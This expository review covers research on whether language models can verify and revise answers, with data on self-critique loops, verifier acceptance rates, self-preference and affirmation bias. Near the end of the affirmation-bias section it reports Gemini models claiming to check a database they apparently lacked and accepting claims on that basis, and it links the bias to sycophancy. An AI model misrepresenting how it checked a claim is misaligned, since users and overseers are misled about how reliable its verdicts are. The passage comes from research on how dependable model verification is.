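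### Checking by solving again

A verifier without an answer key can solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the one it is checking. Zhou and colleagues read verifiers' reasoning and found that models often do this. The check is only as reliable as the verifier's own solution. As problems got harder, verifiers accepted a smaller share of right answers, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no consistent trend.

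Zhou and colleagues examined how often GPT-4o rejected correct answers because its own solution was wrong. They sampled 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty and had GPT-4.1-mini read the reasoning behind GPT-4o's verdicts. In the hard set, 39.1% of the mistaken rejections contained a faulty solution by GPT-4o. In the rest, GPT-4o either had not worked out its own answer or had made no error in it that GPT-4.1-mini detected.

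Whether this way of checking works depends a great deal on which model wrote the answer. Suppose a solver gets 40 of 100 hard questions right. A different model, the verifier, solves each question again and accepts only answers that match its own. It solves 30% of the questions, and its successes are unrelated to the solver's, so it accepts 12 of the 40 right answers. It accepts a wrong answer only if both models made the same mistake. If that happens on 3 of the 60 wrong answers, then 12 of the 15 accepted answers are right. The verifier rejects 28 right answers, but accuracy rises from 40% among all the answers to 80% among those it accepts.

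If the solver checks its own answers in the same way, it might repeat 36 of its 40 right answers. If its errors come from misconceptions, it would repeat most of those too, perhaps 48 of the 60. It would then accept 84 answers, only 43% of them right. So this method tends to reject another model's right answers and accept the solver's own wrong ones, unless those are slips, which a second attempt seldom repeats.

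Krumdick and colleagues directly tested how well judges check answers by re-solving the question. They gave each judge its own earlier, unverified answer to the question as a reference and asked it to choose between a right and a wrong answer, as before.

| Judge | Question answered correctly: no reference | Question answered correctly: own answer as reference | Question answered wrongly: no reference | Question answered wrongly: own answer as reference |
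|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The reference helped all five judges on questions they had answered correctly. On questions they had got wrong, it lowered agreement or left it unchanged, though some of these differences are within the margin of error. The results were less consistent when judges graded one answer at a time. Llama, for example, did somewhat better with its own answer on the questions it had got wrong.

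A second experiment replaced the judges' answers with deliberately false ones. People edited the experts' solutions to reach a wrong result while keeping their style. With these as references, judges rejected many right answers. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall agreement with the experts fell from 0.46 without a reference to 0.21 with a false one. References from unrelated questions did not have this effect, so the false content misled the judges, not the extra text. Occasionally a judge identified the reference as wrong and overruled it.

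Checking an answer by re-solving the question can do worse than guessing. If a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right answer. When the solver is also wrong, both models are choosing between the same two wrong options and agree about half the time, so the verifier rejects only about half the wrong answers. Its accuracy is then 0% on right answers and about 50% on wrong ones, an average of 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. With ten options, two wrong models agree only about one time in nine, and the average rises to 44%. Zhou and colleagues give this explanation for the scores below 50% that they found on hard reasoning questions, some of which had three options.

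### Why models accept answers like their own

Lu and colleagues had models judge their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Self-verification raised accuracy least, and better solvers did not benefit from it more. Judging other models in the same family helped a little more, and judging models from other families helped most. As models became better solvers, their false acceptance rate rose for their own answers and for others from the same family, but fell slightly for answers from other families.

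Lu and colleagues calculated these gains from the verdicts, then tested them by running the procedure the gains are meant to predict. In 144 pairings of solver and verifier, the solver produced up to ten answers, stopping when the verifier accepted one. The actual improvements tracked the calculated ones, and more closely with ten attempts than with three.

Family membership is a crude measure of likeness, so Lu and colleagues measured how similar the models' solutions were. They used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The more alike the solver's and verifier's solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. For pairs from different families, the gain from checking also fell as similarity rose. A second measure, based on the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text, showed the same trend.

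Training models to reason better raised solving accuracy by an average of 35.4% for Qwen3 models and 8.2% for Qwen2.5 models. In both families, the trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers than the base models did and gained less from self-verification, but they became more useful for judging answers from other model families.

Resemblance could explain these results, but so could the difficulty of the errors. As a model gets better at solving problems, the mistakes it still makes may be harder for anyone to see. In self-verification, the solver and the verifier improve together, so a stronger verifier faces errors that are harder to detect.

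Zhou and colleagues found clear evidence of this second effect. In maths, the share of wrong answers that Qwen2.5-72B accepted (F) rose from 32% when they came from Llama 3.1 8B to 83% when they came from Qwen3-32B, a stronger solver. The comparison used only problems on which every solver had made at least one error, so the stronger solver's errors did not simply come from harder problems. The two Qwen models are related, which may have contributed, but the pattern held for nearly all verifiers.

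The likely reason is that weak solvers make mistakes that are easier to detect. GPT-4.1-mini searched the wrong answers for contradictions, elementary arithmetic errors, and missing final answers, and these became rarer as the solvers became stronger. A strong solver may instead overlook a case early and then reason correctly from the incomplete list. The resulting argument is coherent even though its conclusion is wrong, so a verifier that checks for consistency finds no error.

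Because of this difference, a weak solver with a good verifier can be nearly as accurate as a stronger solver. On fairly easy maths problems, Gemma 2 9B scored 10.3 percentage points lower than the larger Gemma 2 27B. After GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points.

Strong models can also show small gains because they have little room to improve. A solver that is right 99% of the time can improve by at most one percentage point, however good its verifier is. Song and colleagues therefore also calculated a relative gap, which is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible. With one of their scoring methods, the relative gap rose steadily with pre-training compute. The absolute gap showed no similar trend. The smallest models, such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B, gained nothing with nearly every scoring method, even though they solved some of the problems.

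Song and colleagues found that stronger models improve themselves more, but Lu and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. Part of the disagreement may come from how improvement was measured, since Lu and colleagues report absolute gains. Their own explanation is that *Mind the Gap* tested older models, and that newer reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem.

Resemblance probably still matters after accounting for hard errors, as it did in the medical-image experiment in *Verification Mirage*. Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges on average accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own. The difference was largest when the judges had no reference answer or used their own as the reference, and smaller when they had an expert's reference answer.

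*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) found no such preference in a newer model, Qwen3.6-Plus. The model judged 16,800 answers from ten models, and two independent judges scored them again. Qwen3.6-Plus did not score answers from its own family significantly higher than the other judges did. Right answers were available, so it probably had little reason to rely on its own solutions. The result fits the earlier explanation that models accept their own errors because they find them convincing.

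### Whether models verify more than they solve

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared solving and checking on the same proofs in *Hard2Verify*. They gave 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads and similar competitions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 of the solutions, with 1,860 steps in total. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours marking every step. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked proper justification or relied on an earlier wrong step.

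Each model then judged the steps in its own solutions. For each problem, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps that were right (the solve rate) with the share of steps on which the model's verdict matched the experts' (the verification rate). The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems. They take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the solver it checks.

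However, a verifier that accepts every step would have a verification rate exactly equal to the solve rate, because its verdict is correct whenever the step is. On the whole collection, 1,080 of the 1,860 steps were right, so this verifier would score 58% without checking anything. If *a* is the share of steps that are right, the general relation is

verification rate − solve rate = (1 − *a*)(1 − F) − *a*(1 − T).

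The first term is the share of all steps that are wrong and rejected, and the second is the share that are right and rejected. The verification rate is therefore higher whenever a model rejects more wrong steps than right ones. A verifier that approves nearly every step can meet that condition by rejecting a few obviously wrong steps.

The acceptance rates that Pandit and colleagues report for each verifier show how demanding the comparison is. The table covers solutions from all three solvers, and its last column can be calculated from T, F and the numbers of right and wrong steps.

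| Verifier | Right steps accepted (T) | Wrong steps accepted (F) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every step | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 87% | 55% |

Llama 3.3 70B scores above the solve rate despite missing nine in ten wrong steps, so a score above the solve rate is weak evidence that a model can check proofs. GPT-5, by contrast, can tell wrong steps from right ones. It rejected about 614 of the 780 wrong steps and only about 61 of the 1,080 right ones. Qwen2.5 7B accepted wrong steps slightly more often than right ones. Pandit and colleagues note that the models' ranking as verifiers roughly follows their ability to solve hard maths problems, and that the weaker verifiers fail by marking almost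 every step as correct.

Guessing also raises the verification rate more than the solving rate. A verdict has only two options, so a coin toss gets half of them right, whereas a random attempt at a proof step almost never succeeds. A higher verification rate therefore does not show that checking took less ability than solving. The comparison becomes less informative as solvers improve, because if 95% of steps were right, a verifier that accepted everything would score 95%.

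When a verifier judges whole solutions, rejecting everything becomes the better baseline. It would be right 79% of the time, because 158 of the 200 solutions contained at least one wrong step under the strict marking. GPT-5 was right 92% of the time, rejecting 94% of the faulty solutions and accepting 86% of the sound ones. It was less accurate at finding the mistake, correctly naming the first wrong step in 63% of the faulty solutions when the prompt asked for it.

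Models did not consistently favor their own work when judging proofs. Gemini accepted 93% of the right steps in its own solutions and 85% of those in GPT-5's, which could reflect a preference for its own work. Gemini also missed errors most often in its own solutions, but GPT-5 missed a larger share of the errors in Gemini's solutions than in its own, so Gemini's mistakes may just have been harder to see. All three verifiers found errors most easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, which got only 4 of its 72 proofs entirely right.

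More reasoning made some verifiers considerably better. Pandit and colleagues scored verifiers on the share of correct steps they accepted and the share of wrong steps they rejected, combined so that the score is high only when both shares are high. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised this score from 61 to 75 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and from 60 to 71 for the smaller gpt-oss-20B. A majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments by gpt-oss-20B barely helped, apparently because the judgments tended to miss the same errors.

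## Judging a fact that the model cannot recall

Someone who doubts a step in a proof can work through it again, but nobody can work out the score of a 2013 basketball game by reasoning. A model either learned the score in training or did not. Checking an answer is therefore most likely to require the same knowledge as answering when the question is about a fact like this. If so, a model that cannot recall the score should be unable to tell it from a false one.

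A language model that cannot recall a fact may still be able to judge an answer that states it. People often recognize a name that they could not recall unprompted. A model also has fewer options when it judges an answer, because it only has to choose between two words, whereas producing the answer requires finding the right sequence from its whole vocabulary.

Calderon and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they reversed questions. If an article mentions that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model may correctly answer where Oasis first played but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the article, and 74% when the question reversed it. In multiple-choice versions, the reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models.

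### Teaching models invented facts

Nobody outside the AI companies can count how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre therefore used 150 invented facts in *The Future of Facts*, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and included a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

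The training text contained only statements. After each pass through it, the researchers asked the models to recall the fact ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and to judge true and false claims about it. They asked separately whether each claim was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a model that tended to agree would not appear to know the fact.

Models learned to verify facts before they could recall them, in all four families and at both sizes. At one stage, they judged claims with accuracy well above chance but recalled almost nothing. More training usually closed this gap, and did so faster in larger models, but Phi-4 Mini still had a gap at the end. The training loss, the usual measure of how well a model has learned its text, could fall steadily throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

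Verification also outlasted recall when the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while verification declined more gradually and then levelled off. It levelled off at a higher point in larger models and in models that had trained for longer on the invented facts.

In a third experiment, the researchers changed the answer in every training sentence, as if a different drug now cured the disease. The models switched to the new answer and almost never gave the old one. But when asked to verify answers, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state, and note that nothing in the new sentences marked the old answer as wrong. Real updates often leave this out too. For example, a page that names a company's current chief executive may not mention that the previous one has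 left.

The false claims about the invented facts were fairly easy to reject. They linked the invented drug to a real disease such as malaria, because a claim about two invented things has no clear truth value. A model could reject them using what it already knew about malaria, and it might accept the true claim merely because the two names had appeared together. The update is a harder test because the old and new answers had both appeared with the same disease, and the models failed to reject the false one.

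### Three regimes of exposure

The experiments suggest that a model needs less exposure to a fact to recognise it than to recall it. With too little exposure, the model can do neither. With more, it can recognise the fact but not recall it, and with enough it can do both.

Davidson and colleagues looked for these regimes in commercial models by testing OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families on three kinds of record from 2002 to 2024. Closing values of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, get a lot of coverage. Scores from the NBA, the American basketball league, get less, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery get very little. The researchers made false versions of these records by shifting a closing value by up to 2%, changing a score by 1 to 10 points, or altering two of the five main lottery numbers.

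As expected, older events tended to fall in the first two regimes and recent ones in the third, and the better-covered records reached the third regime earlier. Lottery numbers did not fully reach it in any year. The amount of coverage is assumed from the type of record and its date, so this is weaker evidence about exposure than the experiments with invented facts, but it shows that the same pattern occurs in models people actually use.

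Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of an NBA game from around 2013, and Alice is right. On games from this period, GPT 5.4 recalled the score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of true scores (T) and rejected 88% of false ones, so F was 12%. If Alice and Bob each ask it to verify their score, there are four possible outcomes:

| Alice's true score | Bob's false score | Calculation | Chance |
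|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Rejected | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Rejected | Accepted | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Accepted | Accepted | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Rejected | Rejected | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

The model upholds Alice alone about 70% of the time and Bob alone 2.4% of the time, although it does no better than a coin toss when asked for the score directly. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two verdicts are independent. If they are not, the chance that it upholds Alice alone could be from 68% to 80%, so the conclusion barely depends on the assumption.

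These rates include games whose scores the model could recall, but recall cannot explain all the good verdicts. Even if GPT 5.4 accepted every true score it could recall, it must also have accepted 30 of the 50 in every hundred that it could not recall, or 60%, to reach 80% overall. It accepted at most 24% of the false scores for games it could not recall, even if it rejected every false score for the games it could. The margins of error are five to seven points, and the difference between 60% and 24% would vanish only if all three estimates behind these figures were off by their full margin in the unfavourable direction.

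So a model that cannot recall a fact may still recognise it. This refutes the simplest version of the argument about self-critique, in which a model that cannot answer a question cannot judge an answer to it either. It does not refute the version about missing knowledge, because a model in the second regime has learned something about the fact, though too little to produce it. Some of that knowledge may be crude. For instance, a model that has learned only who won a basketball game could reject false scores in which the other team wins. In the first regime, where the model has learned almost nothing about the fact, it can neither recall nor recognise it, as the argument predicts.

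Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap on factual questions because their models had seen those facts often enough to be in the third regime. The result may also be due to Song and colleagues having models score their own answers, whereas the false scores and prices came from the experimenters.

### Why a model's own errors are harder to reject

How often a model rejects false answers depends heavily on which false answers it is given. Davidson and colleagues tested this with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States. They asked models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week. For the false claims, they used either a random song from the top ten or a song that had held the same rank in a nearby week. For both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the odds of rejecting the claim were about 40% lower with the song from a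 nearby week. The difference was largest for adjacent weeks and had faded when the weeks were five apart.

A model's own wrong answer is likely to be a near miss of this sort, because it is the answer the model found most plausible. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Google's Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions and then had it judge its own answers. It accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so accuracy rose from 75.5% among all its answers to about 82% among those it accepted. When Gemma rejected a wrong answer, it nearly always changed it, but only about a third of those changes produced the right answer.

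In a second test, on 1,929 of the questions, the researchers compared Gemma's own errors with wrong answers written by GPT-4o. Gemma accepted 59% of its own errors, 31% of GPT-4o's plausible wrong answers, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of those that were unrelated. It accepted at least 97% of right answers throughout, so the lower rates were not just the result of Gemma becoming stricter overall.

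The gap between 59% and 31% is not a fair measure of how much a model favours its own errors. Gemma judged the substitutes on every question, including the many it could answer, but its own errors came only from questions it had got wrong. Suppose it got about a quarter of these questions wrong, as in the main test, and also accepted 59% of the plausible substitutes on those. Accepting about 22% of them on the other questions would then give 31% overall. The results are therefore compatible with Gemma having no preference for its own errors.

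*Verification Mirage* found that models judging answers about medical images favored their own errors, but this finding is open to a similar doubt. A model judging another model's error may know the right answer, which is less likely when the error is its own. The errors did tend to persist in the study. When models answered again without seeing their first wrong answer, they repeated it or gave a compatible one in 79% of cases.

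For self-critique, it matters little whether a model accepts its errors because they are its own or because it cannot answer the questions, since both are true whenever it reviews its own wrong answer. The relevant F for Gemma is therefore 59% or 68%. A figure from supplied answers, such as the 12% for basketball scores, can make self-critique look much more reliable than it is.

A model may also accept a claim partly because the claim was presented to it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. They suggest that a model that has learned nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

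One experiment tested the idea on 1,000 trivia questions. Qwen3-8B generated ten candidate answers to each question and judged every candidate separately. Its confidence in the candidates was then added up, with answers that had the same meaning counted only once. The total should be about 1 if the model can recall the answer, and near 0 if it cannot and its judgments reflect that. Some totals were near 0 on questions the model had got wrong, but the average and the median were both higher on those questions than on the ones it had got right. The model therefore tended to accept more mutually incompatible answers where it could recall less. A firm misconception would not produce this pattern, because the model would then accept one wrong answer and reject the rest.

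Wang and Stengel-Eskin correct the model's confidence in an answer by dividing it by the model's total confidence across incompatible answers. If the model gives 60% to each of two birth years, the total is 120% and the corrected confidence in each is 50%. The correction shows that the original 60% was not evidence for either year, but it does not identify the correct year.

A model reviewing its own mistake has the further disadvantage that it may never see the right answer, whereas in the dispute between Alice and Bob one party proposes it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions, on subjects such as a person's spouse or a book's author, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question.

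Ranking answers by asking the models whether each one was true worked better than ranking them by the probability of generating them. This is evidence that models can recognize correct answers they cannot recall, and here the models had generated most of the candidates themselves. But asking them did not always separate right answers from wrong ones. When asked which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine, Gemma 2 9B gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a score of 0.98.

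Gekhman and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that used the models' internal states to judge answers, and it did better still. Using it to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates wherever it was missing, accuracy reached 32.0%. In some cases, the model's internal states contained enough information to pick out the right answer even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. A critique that only accepts or rejects the model's own answers cannot reach the right one in these cases.

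### The bias towards affirmation

On the share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, most models were better at accepting true claims than at rejecting false ones. Davidson and colleagues measure this affirmation bias as the share of true claims accepted minus the share of false claims rejected. This is T − (1 − F), or T + F − 1, where T and F are the shares of true and false claims accepted. The table gives averages over the three kinds of record, first at low and then at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

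| Model | Facts recalled (low effort) | True claims accepted (T) | False claims accepted (F) | Affirmation bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82%, then 90% | 36%, then 39% | 18, then 29 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71%, then 91% | 46%, then 57% | 18, then 49 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49%, then 69% | 71%, then 83% | 20, then 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82%, then 86% | 17%, then 16% | −1, then 2 |
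| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89%, then 90% | 25%, then 23% | 14, then 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 35% | 78%, then 63% | 44%, then 37% | 22, then 0 |

At low effort, the two smaller Gemini models were biased, while the largest had practically no bias. In the GPT family, the bias was about the same at every size. Davidson and colleagues link the bias to sycophancy, but a model that is unsure and assumes most claims it reads are true would produce the same figures.

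More reasoning made the GPT models accept more true and false claims, which increased their bias. For GPT 5.4, acceptance of true claims rose more, so T minus F also rose, from 46 points to 51. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, more reasoning removed the bias, but T minus F fell from 34 points to 26. A smaller bias therefore does not necessarily mean that a model checks claims better.

The extra effort barely changed recall, whereas Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning let models recover many facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. Their baseline was no reasoning, while the models compared here already reasoned a little before the extra effort. Lottery numbers and closing prices may also have fewer associations that could help a model retrieve them.

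GPT 5.4 Nano accepted more false claims than true ones. A general tendency to affirm cannot explain this, since it would raise both rates. The wording of the questions may be part of the reason. Two Gemini responses reproduced in the paper suggest that some questions asked whether a statement was correct and others whether it was incorrect. If the second wording was used mainly for false claims, a model inclined to answer "False" would seem to reject true claims and accept false ones. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar inclination in English, where the models it tested leaned towards answering "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing, but no clear pattern in German or Polish. The rate at which a model affirms claims may therefore change with the wording of the question.

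Some models declined to answer when asked to recall a fact. GPT 5.4 Nano refused often, especially about the lottery, which is sensible for a model that recalled none of the facts correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused most often on the lottery, which it recalled worst, less on basketball, and least on share prices, which it recalled best. But no model in the study refused to give a verdict. Gemini models often claimed to be checking a database, though as far as Davidson and colleagues know, they had no web search. In one response about a 2002 lottery draw, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it could not look up the numbers, then accepted them on the grounds that statements in such prompts are often accurate.

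## What critique-and-revise loops do to accuracy

In a critique-and-revise loop, a model judges an answer and then revises it, which may correct the answer, make a correct answer wrong, or replace one mistake with another. Early reports were encouraging. For instance, a prompting method called RCI seemed to add about 7 percentage points to accuracy on school maths problems and 15 on questions about everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues repeated such experiments to find out where the gains came from.

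### Gains that depended on an answer key

The experiments used 1,319 school maths problems (GSM8K), 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA), and 100 questions that require combining several facts, which the models had to recall from memory (HotpotQA). GPT-4 was tested on 200 questions from each of the two larger sets. A model could critique and revise each answer up to twice. In one version, a program checked each answer against the answer key and ended the loop as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer.

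| Model | Test | First answer | With answer key | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

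When the loop uses the answer key to decide which answers to revise, accuracy cannot fall, because correct answers are never revised. The gains need not come from the critiques. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that eliminated each rejected option and guessed among the rest would fix half of the wrong answers in two tries. Starting from GPT-3.5's first answers, the program would reach about 88%, close to what GPT-3.5 achieved with its critiques. Starting from GPT-4's first answers, it would reach 91%, well above the 85.5% GPT-4 achieved with its critiques.

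Without the answer key, the gains disappeared. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the maths problems, and when it changed an answer, it made right answers wrong more often than it corrected wrong ones. On CommonSenseQA, its accuracy halved in one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test are all somewhat relevant to the question, so asking the model to look for problems with its answer easily pushes it towards another option.

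### How much depends on the wording

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that the phrase "find problems" biased earlier tests by pushing models to change their answers. It reports that every model tested improved when the prompt asked only whether the answer was correct and the temperature, which controls how random the output is, was set to zero.

Huang and colleagues had tested a similar prompt, "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", as one of several on two models at zero temperature. After two rounds, GPT-4 Turbo answered one fewer question in 200 correctly on each test. Llama 2 70B fell from 62% to 41.5% on maths and from 64% to 43% on everyday knowledge. The milder wording removed nearly all the harm for the stronger model but produced no gain, and the weaker model still became much less accurate. The paper that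 defends self-correction also makes the modest claim that self-correction is similar to other prompt-engineering techniques.

*Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how the failures arise in ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek models. Asking the models to reconsider made them waver in both their intermediate and final answers. On simple factual questions, the wording of the request biased the answer, and on complex tasks the mistakes resembled human cognitive biases. Repeating the original question reduced the problem, as did fine-tuning on a few examples. Repeating a question gives a model no new information, so the models already had the knowledge to keep at least some of the correct answers they lost.

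### Swapping the critic for a reliable checker

Puzzles don't need an answer key, because a simple program can check any proposed solution. Stechly and colleagues used three kinds. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. In the planning problems, the player finds a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. These problems are worded either in plain terms (Blocksworld) or with the names of the actions and properties disguised (Mystery Blocksworld).

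GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each type. In the self-critique loop, it proposed a solution, judged it, and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. It could see all its earlier attempts and critiques. Other versions replaced GPT-4 as the critic with a program that never errs. In some, the program reported only whether the solution was right, and in others it also pointed out the first mistake. In a final version, GPT-4 got the same prompt up to 15 times, without feedback, until the program accepted an answer.

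| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Program: right or wrong | Program: first mistake | Program: fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

With 100 problems of each type, a fall from 5% to 3% could easily be chance. The collapse in graph colouring and the gain in Blocksworld are less likely to be due to chance, and GPT-4's verdicts partly explain both. In a separate test, GPT-4 accepted 85% of correct Blocksworld plans (T) and 19% of wrong ones (F). In graph colouring, it accepted only 4% of correct solutions (5 of 118) and about 7% of wrong ones (25 of 382).

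If each new attempt had been as good as the first, a verifier with so little information should have left accuracy near 16%, so the later attempts must have been worse. GPT-4's critiques of colourings probably misled the solver, because they often referred to connections that did not exist and each critique became part of the next prompt. Accurate critiques helped in Blocksworld, where naming the first mistake raised accuracy to 87%, while fresh attempts reached 68%, or 72% with 25 attempts. On the other problems, the content of the feedback made little difference.

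*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) later reported much larger gains on block problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5% when it criticised its own plans, and to 89.3% when it took a majority vote over five critiques. With an external checker, accuracy reached 91.5%. On Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4's self-critique had failed completely, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 37.8%.

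Most of this improvement seems to come from the specific instructions given to the critic. The prompt listed the rules and told the model to go through the plan one action at a time, check that the action was allowed, and write down the resulting state. On a larger set of problems, this raised accuracy from 56% to 80%. Accuracy was 74% when Bohnet and colleagues left out the rules, and 64% when they also dropped the step-by-step procedure but still asked the model to check every action. With only a general request to reason through the plan, it was 57.5%, hardly better than with no critique.

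These results fit the argument that a critic needs the knowledge to judge an answer. The prompt contained all the information needed to check a plan, and the model could check it once the prompt explained how. Ability still mattered, since the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

### What makes a test unfair

By 2024, studies of critique-and-revise loops had reported both successes and failures. Kamoi and colleagues attributed many of the successes to unrealistic loops or unfair tests. They call a loop unrealistic if it uses correct answers, which nobody would have in practice. *Reflexion* did this on HotpotQA. They call a test unfair if the first answer is worse than it needs to be. In *Constitutional AI*, only the revision prompt asked for a harmless reply. Some of the first prompts in *Self-Refine* contained worked examples with wrong labels, while the revision prompts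 were sound.

Huang and colleagues measured how much a weak first prompt can affect the results of revision. One task in *Self-Refine* asks for text that contains a given set of words. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put clearer instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and the original revision loop lowered the score to 75.1%.

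Outside information can also make a comparison unfair. If a system searches the web only when revising, its answer may improve simply because of the search, which it could have done before first answering. Kamoi and colleagues see running a program to test it as different, because the model has to write the program first.

"When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?", a survey of self-correction research, set aside unrealistic and unfair tests and found no major study in which a prompted model successfully corrected itself on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks that are unusually easy to check, such as the Game of 24 or listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. But models can still get a check wrong when it is easy in principle. In a test by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected about a fifth of the correct Game of 24 solutions it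 was shown, in some cases after correctly calculating that the expression equaled 24.

A critique-and-revise loop calls the model several times, so a fair comparison gives other methods the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues compared a debate between three copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote over separate answers. With nine responses each, the debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and the vote scored 88.2%. The debate beat a single answer, which scored 76.7%, but having more answers to choose from seems to have helped more than the criticism.

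### The break-even rule

Whether a loop helps depends on the accuracy of the first answers (*a*) as well as on the correction rate (c) and the loss rate (k):

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)c − *a*k.

This is positive when c is greater than *a*(c + k), and therefore when

*a* < c / (c + k).

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) uses this rule to study what happens when users challenge a model's answers, but it applies to any revision. The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. If revision repairs 40% of wrong answers and ruins 10% of right ones, break-even is 40/(40 + 10), or 80%. A solver that starts at 70% accuracy gains 5 points, and one that starts at 90% loses 5. A more cautious reviser, with rates of 4% and 1%, has the same break-even, but the gain and the loss shrink to half a point.

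The rule follows from arithmetic, so it always holds for the questions used to measure the rates. It predicts results on new questions only if the rates stay the same, and they usually won't if the new questions are much harder or easier. On questions it knows nothing about, a model will have a low *a*, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, but its correction rate will probably be low too.

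### Logic formulas and very hard questions

Stav and colleagues published all four outcomes of revision for newer models, so the rule can be applied to them. The table compares results on 234 satisfiability (SAT) problems, where the model must find true-or-false values that make a formula true, with results on 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Every figure is a share of all items.

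| Task | Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Stayed right | Stayed wrong |
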